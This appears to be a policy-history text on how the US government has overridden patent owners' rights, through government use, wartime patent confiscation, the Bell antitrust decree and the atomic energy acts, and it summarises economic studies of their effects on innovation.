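Like a radio license, a patent is a temporary federal grant of an exclusive right. The inventor publishes how the invention works and in return can sue anyone who makes, uses or sells it without permission. American patents lasted 17 years from grant for most of the twentieth century, and now usually last 20 years from the application. Until a patent expires, its owner can license the invention on any terms or refuse to license it.

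The federal government has overridden patent owners' right to refuse a license in several ways. All of them left the patent in place, unlike the 1946 law in which Congress abolished patents on atomic weapons.

| Route | Who could use the inventions | What the owners received |
|---|---|---|
| Government use, since 1910 | Federal agencies and, since 1918, their contractors | Reasonable compensation |
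| Aircraft patent pool, 1917 | Companies that joined the pool | A share of a fixed fee per airplane |
| Wartime confiscation, 1918 | American firms that took a license | None of the license fees |
| Bell antitrust settlement, 1956 | Almost any applicant | Nothing for existing patents, reasonable fees for later ones |

### Government use and the aircraft pool

Under section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, the federal government can use any patented invention without the owner's permission, and so can a contractor acting with the government's consent. The owner cannot stop them and can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation." The government does not have to declare an emergency or negotiate first.

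Congress made this rule in two steps. In 1910 it let patent owners sue the government for payment, which many had been unable to do. The German arms maker Krupp was then trying to stop the U.S. Army from making guns that used the company's patents. In *Crozier v. Krupp* (1912), the Supreme Court held that Krupp could get payment but not an order stopping the Army, because the government had in effect taken a license by eminent domain, its power to buy property from an unwilling owner. In 1918 the Court held that a shipyard could be liable for infringing a turbine patent in Navy destroyers. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, warned Congress that this made manufacturers reluctant to take war orders. Congress then made the government liable in their place.

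Suppose the government needs a million doses of a patented drug that sells for $10 a dose, and another manufacturer offers to make them for $1.50 each. If a court later awards the patent owner $1 a dose, the government pays $2.5 million instead of $10 million. The owner can still charge everyone else $10. Officials have also used the option of buying elsewhere to bargain for lower prices. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to bypass Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price to the government from $1.77 to 95 cents a pill.

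Contractors did not yet have this protection when the United States entered the First World War. The Wright brothers had patented a way to keep an airplane level, and their rival Glenn Curtiss held patents of his own, so anyone who built a modern airplane risked lawsuits from both patent holders. The Wrights' successor, Wright-Martin, wanted 5% of every manufacturer's sales and at least $10,000 a year.

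In March 1917 Congress set aside $1 million to buy or condemn the main airplane patents. A federal advisory committee proposed a pool instead, and that July the leading companies formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association. Members could use one another's patents for $200 per airplane. Wright-Martin received $135 of each fee and Curtiss $40, up to $2 million each, and the association kept the rest.

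The owners signed voluntarily, but they knew that Congress could condemn their patents if they refused. The claim that the patents had held up production is disputed. Ron Katznelson and John Howells argued in 2015 that it was false, and that the government, which bought nearly all American aircraft, used it to push down royalties. The pool outlived the emergency by decades, ending in 1975 with a consent decree after the Justice Department complained that it discouraged aircraft companies from competing in research.

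### The German chemical patents

Before World War I, German firms dominated synthetic chemistry. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) reports that they received 70% of the American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let American companies use enemy-owned patents for the war effort. A week before the armistice in November 1918, Congress extended the law to confiscate all enemy-owned patents.

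The government took 4,706 German-owned patents, and American firms eventually licensed 1,246 of them, according to Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*. Two companies, Bayer and BASF, had owned 859 of the licensed patents. (Moser and Voena count only 727 licensed patents in their own study.)

The government sold the patents for about $270,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a private corporation that the American industry had organized. The foundation's president, Francis Garvan, also became the official in charge of seized enemy property. The foundation licensed the patents to any American company on equal terms, at below-market rates, and still collected nearly $700,000 in royalties. A later administration sued to undo the sale. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld the sale and ruled that the Constitution does not forbid the government from confiscating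 enemy property. The German companies had paid for the research and borne its risks, but they lost control of their American patents and the income from them.

Moser and Voena tested whether the licenses led Americans to invent more. They collected 128,953 American patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 classes of chemicals, which the patent office divided into 7,248 narrow subclasses. American firms had licensed German patents in 336 of these subclasses. Many other things changed after the war, including tariffs and scientific training, so a simple rise in American patents would prove little. Moser and Voena therefore used a method called **difference-in-differences**, which compares changes in the licensed subclasses with changes in the others:

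effect = (change in licensed subclasses) − (change in unlicensed subclasses)

Suppose that American inventors' patents rose from 0.20 to 0.75 a year in the average licensed subclass, and from 0.30 to 0.70 in the average unlicensed one. The estimated effect of licensing is the difference between the two increases, 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 patents a year. The subtraction removes the influence of anything that affected all chemicals equally.

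Moser and Voena's main estimate was 0.151 extra patents a year in each licensed subclass. The average subclass produced 0.619 American patents a year after the war, so this is an increase of about 24%. Across their tests, they summarize the effect as about 20%.

The comparison could still mislead if something other than licensing had favored the licensed subclasses, most obviously the absence of German competitors, who had been strongest in those fields. But German inventors soon returned. They received 259 American patents in these classes in 1911, 32 in 1919, and 353 in 1930. French inventors also faced less German competition during the war but could not take licenses, and their patenting did not rise in the licensed subclasses.

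American firms also chose which patents to license, which would make the estimate too high if they had picked fields that were about to grow anyway. They seem instead to have picked fields where they were weak. Before the war, Americans had produced 85% of the patents in all subclasses where German patents became available, but only 50% in those where firms took licenses. Moser and Voena also found a larger effect when they used all the confiscated patents, which American firms had not chosen, to predict where licensing would occur.

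The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The patent office listed many patents under several subclasses, so one invention could be counted more than once. When Moser and Voena used only primary subclasses, the estimated increase fell to 8% and was no longer statistically significant, although gains were still significantly larger in subclasses with more licenses. High tariffs also protected American chemical makers throughout the 1920s and 1930s. Moser and Voena could compare one protected chemical with another, but they could not measure how much licensing would have achieved without the tariffs.

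### Whether German firms invented less

*Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) used German patent records to compare firms whose American patents had been licensed with other German firms. Invention by the affected firms rose by 30% after the confiscation. This counts against the usual objection to compulsory licensing, which is that inventors will do less research if they expect to lose control of the results.

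One explanation is that competition gives a company more reason to develop something new once it can no longer rely on an old patent to keep rivals out. The 2015 version of the study found the largest increases in fields that had previously had little competition. It also suggested that companies may have filed some of the extra patents, which were of low value, mainly to block competitors. Baten and colleagues judged a patent's value by whether its owner kept paying Germany's steep renewal fees, and found a smaller increase among patents that owners kept renewing.

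The finding is strong evidence against the prediction that these firms would give up on research, but weaker evidence that compulsory licensing is generally harmless to inventors. The companies lost their U.S. patents but kept their German patents, factories and chemists. They could also reasonably treat the seizure as a consequence of losing a war rather than a rule that would apply to their next invention.

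### Bell's patents after 1956

The Bell System was a regulated monopoly that controlled nearly every part of the American telephone business. Its parent company, AT&T, owned or controlled 85% of local and 98% of long-distance telephone facilities. Its local companies bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Bell Labs did the research, and its inventions included the transistor and the solar cell.

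In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), the Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for weapons research and lobbied against a breakup. The attorney general then invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury," and in 1954 the company offered to license its patents.

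The consent decree of January 24, 1956, required Bell to license its existing patents free to anyone except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had agreements to share patents with it. It also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Bell had to license later patents too, but could charge reasonable royalties on them. The judge heard no testimony and decided none of the disputed facts, according to a later ruling in the same case, *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.* (1981).

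AT&T's president, Cleo Craig, called the terms "severe" in a statement that the trade magazine Broadcasting printed. He added that the relationships between Bell's manufacturing, research and telephone companies would "remain intact." Investors seem to have thought the company had done well. In early 1954, as the outline of a settlement emerged, AT&T's shares gained about 11% relative to other large companies.

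Before the licenses became free, Bell had charged between 1% and 6% of a product's sale price. But its shareholders had borne less of the risk than those of an ordinary company, because regulators set telephone prices to give Bell a return on its capital. Telephone customers had therefore paid for much of the research, and the military had paid for some of it.

Watzinger and colleagues measured what others did with the patents by counting citations. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if those are free to use. They matched each Bell patent with patents from other companies that had:

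- appeared in the same year,
- belonged to the same class of technology, and
- received the same number of citations before 1949.

For a 1945 Bell amplifier patent with two early citations, for example, the controls would be other 1945 amplifier patents with two early citations. To exclude the effects of any change in Bell's behavior after the lawsuit, the main analysis used only patents that came out before 1949. It matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 controls.

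The two groups received almost the same number of citations from 1949 to 1954. Citations to Bell's patents rose above the other group's in 1955, when companies could already expect free licenses, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the study expired. Without the decree, each Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies. It received 0.020 more, or 17%. Most of the increase came from newcomers, meaning companies and individuals that had begun patenting less than ten years earlier and had fewer than ten patents before 1949.

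| Who cited Bell's patents | Change in citations, 1955–60 |
|---|---|
| All other companies and inventors | +17% |
| Young and small ones | +32% |
| Older or larger ones | +6% |
| Companies that already shared patents with Bell | No measurable change |

The last row helps check whether Bell's patents had simply become more relevant in 1955, in which case General Electric and RCA should have cited them more often too. The pattern also suggests that small inventors gained most because Bell had preferred to trade licenses for licenses, and companies with few patents had little to offer.

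The decree led to roughly 1,000 additional citations in total. Watzinger and colleagues value the resulting patents at up to $5.7 billion in today's money, but this assumes that nobody would have made any of those inventions without free access to Bell's. In the narrow fields where Bell had patents, the total number of new patents rose by about 25% compared with similar fields. But that increase began in 1953, before the decree, and part of it probably reflects Bell's earlier decision to license the transistor.

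### Why telephones did not change

The free licenses had no measurable effect in the market for telephone equipment, which the government had sued to open up. Nearly all the additional citations came from patents in other fields, such as measuring instruments and audio equipment. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, also finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

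A free license let a newcomer make a better telephone, but the newcomer had almost nobody to sell it to, because Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. In measuring instruments, by contrast, Bell owned useful patents but did not control the customers, and the decree kept Bell from entering the business.

The evidence does not support the explanation that telephone technology had little room left for improvement. Bell kept filing new telecommunications patents after the decree, and citations to its telecommunications patents followed a similar trend to citations to patents in other fields. Officials had foreseen the result. In 1954 Stanley Barnes, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had said that licensing would be "only good window dressing" because Western Electric's position was already secure.

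The Xerox case supports the same explanation. In 1975 a settlement required Xerox, which dominated the photocopier market, to license its copier patents. Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, finds that other companies then invented more within the copier industry itself, and that Japanese competitors accounted for the increase. Xerox did not own the offices that bought copiers, so a company with a better machine could find customers as soon as it had the right to make one.

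In the telephone business, the government eventually returned to its original plan. It sued AT&T again in 1974, and the Bell System broke up ten years later.

### Inventions that already existed

Both the chemical licenses and the Bell decree applied to existing inventions, so a permanent policy of compulsory licensing may discourage invention more than these cases suggest.

Imagine a company that can spend $50 million on research. If the research produces a patent it controls, it expects to earn $80 million, but if the government forces it to license the patent, it will earn only $40 million. Once the company has spent the money, a compulsory license costs it $40 million and the public still has the invention. But if the company had been certain of the license in advance, it would never have done the research. If it thought a license merely possible, with probability *p*, its expected earnings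 would be:

$80 million − (*p* × $40 million)

This exceeds the $50 million cost as long as *p* is below 75%. Rare wartime seizures may hardly change the company's decision, but routine seizures could stop the project.

Bell's behavior shows that owners respond when they expect a compulsory license. The decree freed only patents that had already been issued. From early 1955, Bell's pending applications took longer than other companies' to become patents, as one would expect if Bell was stalling to get past the cutoff.

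But Bell did not cut its research. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1955 and 15,000 in 1965. AT&T spent about the same share of its revenue on research as before. Bell built on its own older patents slightly less often, but the drop was much smaller than the increase among other companies. It also shifted its work toward telecommunications, the only business the decree left open to it.

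Bell's case is hard to generalize from because the company had unusual reasons to keep spending on research. Regulation let it recover research costs from telephone customers, and it could charge for new patents. Watzinger and colleagues say it would be surprising if other companies reacted as little as Bell did. But an earlier draft by Moser and Voena, *Compulsory Licensing* (2009), cites surveys and case studies in which companies did not react drastically to compulsory licenses. The evidence therefore supports occasional compulsory licensing of existing patents much better than it supports a standing rule that every important invention must be shared.

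### What the patents left out

A patent is supposed to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, but owners often leave out details that matter in manufacturing, and some of what their workers know is hard to write down. This missing knowledge limits what a license can achieve, and it is also relevant to proposals to make AI companies share their models.

BASF's American patents on the Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer and explosives, specified the temperatures, pressures and design of the apparatus but left out the details of the catalyst, without which the process is useless. American companies needed nearly a decade to replicate the process. During a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug using the confiscated patents.

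Confiscation took away Bayer's legal right to exclude competitors, but Bayer could still charge for what its chemists knew. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired Bayer's American machinery and patents, but it could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The American government had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. Winthrop finally went back to Bayer, which agreed in 1923 to supply the missing knowledge in return for half of Winthrop's profits.

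Du Pont, which took 234 of the German licenses, learned to make dyes mostly by trial and error, at great expense. It also had help from Levinstein, a British company that had bought a confiscated German indigo plant and agreed in a 1916 deal to share its methods, but Du Pont's first batches of indigo still came out green. In the early 1920s, Du Pont hired dye chemists away from German firms.

The timing of Moser and Voena's results fits this history. American firms took most of their licenses between 1919 and 1922, but the increase in patents was not statistically significant until 1927 and reached full strength only in the early 1930s. Since patents took about three years to issue, the main increase in inventive work came six to nine years after most of the licenses. Du Pont's patenting also rose about four times as much in response to its own licenses as to those of other companies. This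 is consistent with the idea that using an invention teaches a company to improve it, but it is not proof, because Du Pont may have chosen licenses that suited its existing research.

Bell shared its knowledge of the transistor much more willingly. It was still fighting the antitrust suit in 1952 and did not want to appear to exploit a monopoly. That April it invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course on transistors, which included a visit to Western Electric's factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Thirty companies then paid a $25,000 advance for a license. Employees who left Bell also spread its knowledge. Gordon Teal, who had improved the transistor at Bell Labs, left for Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, one of its inventors, founded his own company in California.

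Citations to Bell's transistor patents started to rise in 1953, the year after the course, and Watzinger and colleagues estimate a 52% increase. They warn that this is probably too high, because the transistor was so important that no other patents make a fair comparison. The lack of a second jump in 1956, when the royalty fell from 2% to nothing, is more telling. It suggests that for an invention this valuable, getting a license and learning how to use the technology mattered more than the royalty.

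The decree required Bell to provide technical information along with its patents. Foreign companies could use the patents free but did not get this help, and their citations increased less. They may also have had less use for Bell's inventions, so the comparison only suggests that the help mattered.

Other antitrust orders of the period covered know-how as well as patents. In *United States v. General Electric Co.* (1953), a federal district court in New Jersey made General Electric give up its existing patents on electric lamps and provide blueprints and manufacturing information. In 1964 the same court approved a settlement requiring a maker of electrical resistance products to supply know-how, along with patent licenses, to any actual or potential manufacturer.

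## Atomic energy: government monopoly in 1946 and licensed private industry after 1954

Railroads, electric companies and the Bell System were private businesses before the government restricted them, but the government paid for almost all of the development of atomic energy. Congress therefore had little private industry to take over in 1946, when it kept companies out by making the technology a federal monopoly. It let companies own reactors under license from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964, but taxpayers still carried part of the financial risk.

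### A technology built with public money

When a neutron strikes a uranium atom, the atom can split, or fission, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other atoms. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. To get material for a bomb, a government can concentrate the uranium-235 (enrichment) or run a reactor that turns some of the other uranium into plutonium. The 1946 law called both products *fissionable material*. A reactor's heat can also generate electricity, but a reactor running on ordinary uranium makes plutonium even if it was built only for power. A law that kept bomb material out of private hands would therefore restrict power stations too.

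The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime program to build an atomic bomb, spent about $2 billion. It built enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. No private company owned anything comparable, and most of the private property the project took was land. At Oak Ridge the Army condemned about 59,000 acres and removed some 3,000 people, including families who had already lost farms to the Norris Dam.

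James Newman and Byron Miller, two lawyers who helped draft the 1946 law, argued in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that public money had made the whole technology possible. They thought a manufacturer should earn a fair profit on an atomic device that came out of federal research, but should not collect royalties when it had taken no risk. The usual argument for private ownership is that investors deserve the rewards of an invention because they paid for it and risked failure. By that reasoning, taxpayers had earned the rewards of atomic energy. However, Newman and Miller slightly overstated the government's contribution, since physicists in Rome had discovered and patented one of the basic processes before the United States spent anything on it.

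### Civilian or military control

In the fall of 1945, Congress mainly argued about which part of the government should be in charge of atomic energy. The War Department drafted the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run the program. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), most Manhattan Project scientists opposed the bill. They organized a federation to campaign for civilian control.

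Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut proposed a civilian commission with no military role. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to add a military committee to the bill. In the final version, this committee could not overrule the commission, but it could take a dispute to the secretary of war or the Navy, who could take it to the president for a final decision.

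President Truman signed the law on August 1, 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission had five full-time members, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It took over the Manhattan Project's property at the start of 1947. Its first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority.

### What the state owned

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set different rules for each stage of the industry, from mining to finished machines.

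| | Who could own it | What private parties could do |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore in the ground | Landowners, except for new claims on public land | Mine it, but sell it only with a license |
| Plants able to make enough material for a bomb | The Commission | Operate them under contract |
| Fissionable material | The Commission | Borrow limited amounts for research, medicine or licensed uses |
| Atomic weapons | The government | Work on them only with the Commission's authorization |
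| Machines that used atomic energy | Private companies | Make and use them with a license |

The Commission owned fissionable material even when a private laboratory had lawfully made it at its own expense. It owed the laboratory just compensation and could let the laboratory keep possession of the material. If an owner rejected the Commission's valuation, the government paid half that amount at once and the owner could sue for more. Congress had let railroads and radio stations collect a larger share in advance.

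The licenses in the last row were of little use to private power companies, because the Commission could not license a machine that also produced fissionable material, outside narrow exceptions for research. Practical power reactors made plutonium, which is fissionable, so they could not be licensed. The Commission also had to report to Congress on each new commercial use and wait 90 days before licensing it. *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that now licenses reactors, calls the outcome "a virtual government monopoly".

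State ownership of nuclear material did not guarantee that the state knew where it was. In 1965 inspectors could not account for nearly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the government had supplied to a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and nobody has established what happened to it.

### Secrets that nobody had to declare secret

Congress also restricted knowledge. It defined **restricted data** as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except for anything the Commission chose to release. The definition covered data from any source, so an engineer who worked out a reactor design alone, with private money, could break the law by describing it to a foreign colleague. Lawyers later called such information "born secret" because no official had to classify it.

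Anyone who disclosed restricted data to injure the United States faced up to 20 years in prison, or death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it. Contractors could share the data only with employees whom the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had investigated and the Commission had approved. Congress also banned exchanging information about industrial uses with other countries until it was satisfied with international safeguards. The ban cut off Britain, the wartime partner of the United States.

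The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 despite the 1946 law's secrecy rules. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed it secrets from inside the Manhattan Project before the law existed, so the test is weak evidence about whether those rules worked. There is clearer evidence that secrecy harmed civilian industry. Fenton (2023) writes in *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* that classification made it harder for the Atomic Energy Commission to promote peaceful uses, because companies could not see much of the technology.

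The limits of secrecy became clear in 1979, when the government won a temporary court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

### Revoking patents

Secrecy conflicted with the patent system, which requires inventors to publish how their inventions work. The Manhattan Project had dealt with this awkwardly, by filing patent applications and keeping them secret. Captain Robert Lavender, chief patent adviser to the government's wartime research office, told senators that the applications covered every detail of the work, including the bomb, and that the Patent Office kept them in separate safes. He wanted the government to have the earliest claim if outsiders applied for patents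 on the same inventions.

They dismissed the idea of permanently secret patents as absurd, since nobody could litigate one in open court. Congress instead limited the patents themselves in Section 11 of the Act, to different degrees depending on what an invention was for.

| Invention | Rights the patent holder kept | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Device useful only for making fissionable material or weapons | None | Just compensation for an existing patent, a possible award for a new invention |
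| Vacuum pump that also had ordinary industrial uses | All rights outside fissionable material, weapons and atomic research | Just compensation for an existing patent |
| Cyclotron, a machine for physics experiments | All rights except against researchers who built their own | Just compensation for an existing patent |
| Small reactor to drive a ship | All rights, unless the Commission imposed licenses | A reasonable royalty |

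Newman and Miller thought inventors lost almost nothing through full revocation, even though it sounds the harshest. Someone who invented a better way to enrich uranium could not build the equipment without a license and had only one possible customer, the government. The 1910 law on government use of patents already let the government use the invention without permission. Revocation mainly let the Commission order the same equipment from other manufacturers.

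Partial revocation applied, for example, to patents on high-vacuum pumps, which both enrichment plants and other industries needed. The patent holder could still sue a competitor that copied the pump for a lamp factory. But the Commission could license that competitor to make pumps for Oak Ridge, and the patent holder could then only claim compensation. The rule covered anything the plants used, even a hammer or a stepladder. Newman and Miller expected the Commission to buy most such goods from the patent holder anyway, because calculating compensation would be more trouble than it was worth.

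Research got the most freedom. A physicist could copy a patented cyclotron for her own atomic experiments, or build one to improve it, without asking or paying the patent holder. She could not go into business selling copies to other physicists. That restriction preserved most of the manufacturer's market, since few laboratories wanted to build their own. But the exemption also covered development, so a large company experimenting with atomic power could equip an entire laboratory without regard to other companies' patents. Newman and Miller warned that the government might owe substantial compensation as a result.

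### Compulsory licenses for everything else

Inventors could still patent devices for peaceful uses, but the Commission could declare such a patent "affected with the public interest", almost the same phrase the Supreme Court had applied to Chicago's grain elevators. To do so, the Commission had to find that the invention used fissionable material or was essential to using it, and that licensing would serve the Act's purposes.

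Suppose one company patents a valve that every ship reactor needs, and another has a federal license to build ship reactors. Without compulsory licensing, the valve's owner could refuse to license it and control the whole industry through one component. Under Section 11, the reactor builder could use the valve as soon as the Commission made its declaration, and no court could order the builder to stop. If the two companies couldn't agree on a royalty, the Commission would set one.

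The Commission could also buy or condemn a patent. This power was important for medicine, which the drafters had accidentally left out of compulsory licensing. They had exempted medical devices from federal licenses to make them easier to use, but allowed only federal licensees to use other people's patents. A company with a patented cancer treatment could therefore charge whatever patients would pay, unless the government took the patent and compensated the owner.

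Opponents of Section 11 said much more about property than about secrecy. Although the House had voted for the death penalty for leaking atomic data, at one stage it replaced the section with a version that did nothing to keep atomic inventions secret. A former assistant commissioner of patents told a House committee that the original section had come from the Soviet constitution. The Senate had passed that original unanimously, and it survived in the final law.

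### What an inventor could claim

An inventor who wanted payment applied to a Patent Compensation Board, made up of at least two employees of the Commission. The board had to consider:

- how useful, new and important the invention was,
- how much federal research money had gone into it,
- whether the patent would have held up in an ordinary lawsuit, and
- how far the government had actually used the invention, unless the claim was for a royalty.

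It could also consider what the owner had spent, but did not have to. Newman and Miller explained that an inventor may spend far more on a device than it is worth. They also worried that high royalties on an essential device would shut out small manufacturers.

An inventor could appeal to a federal court in Washington, but the court had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The Commission was both the buyer and, in most disputes, the judge of the price. It also held the secret records of what it had used. Bennett Boskey, one of its lawyers, acknowledged in 1950 that an applicant was to a considerable extent "working in the dark".

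Newman and Miller called Section 11 fair and even generous, but they were defending their own work and wrote before the board had decided anything. How generous it was depended on what inventors received.

### The slow-neutron patent

In 1934 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at the University of Rome were firing neutrons at various elements to make them radioactive. The results depended on what their worktable was made of. When Fermi put a block of paraffin wax in the neutrons' path, the radioactivity rose sharply. Hydrogen in the wax slowed the neutrons, which made atomic nuclei more likely to capture them.

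The group applied for patents on the process, and an American one was issued in July 1940. By then Fermi had moved to New York to escape Italy's anti-Semitic laws, and physicists had discovered fission. The reactor that Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942 needed slow neutrons. The process was useful for making plutonium, and the government used it throughout the war.

Officials promised to pay later for patents that predated the project. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) traces what happened to that promise through the correspondence of Fermi, his colleague Emilio Segrè and their business agent, Gabriello Giannini.

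| Date | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 1944 | $450,000 | What Fermi would have accepted |
| October 1945 | About $900,000 | Agreed with Vannevar Bush, head of the wartime research office |
| June 1946 | At least $450,000 | The inventors' offer to sell |
| October 1948 | $1.9 million | Formal claim to the Commission |
| August 1950 | $10 million | Lawsuit against the government |
| Summer 1953 | $300,000 | Paid |

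The 1946 Act moved the negotiations from Bush's office to the Commission, which did not issue rules for claims until June 1948. Giannini then asked for $1 million plus $100,000 a year for the nine years until the patent expired. Boskey replied for the Commission that the patented method was not essential to making fissionable material. He added that the peace treaty with Italy restricted the claims of the inventors who were still Italian citizens. He also said that Fermi had a conflict of interest because he sat on the Commission's scientific advisory committee.

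Giannini and his lawyer sued for $10 million, largely to attract press coverage. Less than a month later one of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union. Commission officials advised Segrè to settle for much less, and the inventors asked for about a third of the 1945 figure. After tax, each of the other inventors received around $28,000, as did Giannini's company. The Commission kept Pontecorvo's share.

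Fermi's group had one of the strongest claims of any atomic inventor. They had done the work before the American program existed, so the rule about federal funding gave the government no reason to pay them less. But the final price reflected their weak bargaining position more than any finding about the invention's value. Prices had also risen by almost half since the original agreement in 1945, so the payment was worth closer to $200,000 in 1945 dollars.

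That does not prove that $900,000 was the right price. Nobody outside the government could check how much it depended on the patent, and a private buyer could not have built a plutonium plant. Newman and Miller had urged the Commission to settle claims as quickly as possible, but this one took almost five years from the formal application. The board paid only one other group, for patents on plutonium, and rejected the rest. The Commission spent $700,000 in total to settle every patent claim.

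Turchetti argues that large companies benefited most, because the government acquired scientists' inventions cheaply and then let contractors such as General Electric and Westinghouse use them. The same law stopped those companies from collecting royalties on many of their own atomic inventions, but they also ran the government's plants, which gave them an advantage over scientists who held patents.

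### Government plants and private operators

The Commission owned the factories and laboratories but employed few of the people who worked in them. General Electric ran Hanford, Monsanto ran the laboratory at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. This system became known as government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO.

Private contractors began operating government-owned atomic plants during the war. Du Pont built Hanford and was its first operator, charging its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly because it did not want the public to think it was profiting from weapons again. Davis, a former director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, writes in *GOCO History in DOE* that recruiting the necessary managers, scientists and engineers as government employees would have been nearly impossible. In 1946 Congress let the arrangement continue.

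The government owned the plants and private contractors managed the daily work, whereas under federal railroad operation shareholders had kept ownership and the government gave the orders. The Commission decided what the plants made, and the president set the amount of fissionable material to be produced each year. Contractors had to report on their work, submit to frequent inspections, and get permission before subcontracting any of it. The government paid their costs, so they risked little of their own money.

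Contractors could still gain influence and experience. In 1949 AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric took over Sandia, a New Mexico laboratory that turned bomb designs into usable weapons. This gave the military another reason to oppose the breakup of AT&T. General Electric and Westinghouse each ran a laboratory that developed reactors for Navy submarines. When utilities began buying reactors, the two companies already had engineers who knew how to build them, and sold most of the early plants.

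Public ownership also left the Commission to regulate its own factories, largely in secret. The factories contaminated soil and groundwater at Hanford and other sites, and the cleanup will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A private owner might have polluted as much, but the government would have had less reason to overlook the pollution.

### Private reactors under license

By 1953 both the Soviet Union and Britain had atomic weapons, so the United States had less of a monopoly to protect through secrecy. That December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing atomic technology for peaceful purposes in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The Commission also wanted to loosen the law. TIME's *Unblocking the Gateway* reported the Commission's plan to let companies design, build and operate reactors, and buy, lease or borrow fuel for them.

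Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. Companies could now own reactors if they got a construction permit and then an operating license, which could last up to 40 years. Congress barred foreign-controlled companies from holding these licenses, as it had with radio. Companies could also get the restricted data they needed for civilian work. The government kept its monopoly on weapons and still owned all the fuel, which it leased to reactor operators. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could take back the fuel or run a private reactor itself, but it had to pay just compensation.

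Inventors regained the right to patent methods of producing fissionable material, but not weapons. Congress kept compulsory licensing for important civilian patents because it feared that the Commission's existing contractors would otherwise patent the field before competitors could enter. The provision covered applications filed in the next five years, and Congress extended it several times, finally to 1979. The government also normally owned inventions that came from its own research contracts.

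Some Democrats wanted the government to build large power reactors as well, much as the Tennessee Valley Authority had built dams. In 1956 the Senate passed a bill ordering the Commission to do so, but the House narrowly rejected it. The Commission subsidized private projects instead. From 1955 it paid for research on them and waived the rent on their fuel for several years.

### Who would pay for an accident

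Owning a reactor exposed a company to a risk that no private insurer would fully cover. A March 1957 study for the Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor near a city could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, though it described such an accident as extremely unlikely. American insurers together offered $60 million of coverage per reactor, more than they had ever offered for any other industrial risk. Westinghouse and General Electric told Congress that they could not risk their companies by bearing the uninsured losses.

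Congress responded in September 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million of damages and the government up to $500 million more. The industry owed nothing beyond that $560 million. In the study's worst case, victims could have recovered 8 cents for each dollar of lost property, even if no one had claimed for injuries or deaths.

The Supreme Court upheld the limit in 1978. It reasoned that Congress could cap liability to encourage private nuclear power, and noted that Congress had promised to consider further help after a larger disaster. From 1975 Congress gradually replaced the government's share with payments that all reactor owners would have to make after an accident at any owner's plant. The industry's total liability is now about $16 billion per accident, and Congress has extended the system to 2065.

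In 1957, Congress granted the nuclear industry's request for a cap on its liability for accidents. Owners could still lose what they spent on a plant, and the cap may have been the only way to get private reactors at all. But people living near a reactor also bore a financial risk, without a share of the profits or much say in how the plant operated. This weakens the argument, often made by defenders of private control, that owners deserve control because they bear the risk.

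### Letting companies own the fuel

Leasing fuel made early reactors cheaper to start, but it also meant that the government owned the fuel in every plant. In August 1964 Congress allowed companies to own enriched uranium and plutonium, and it ended leasing for power reactors in 1973. Companies that owned the material still needed a license to possess it.

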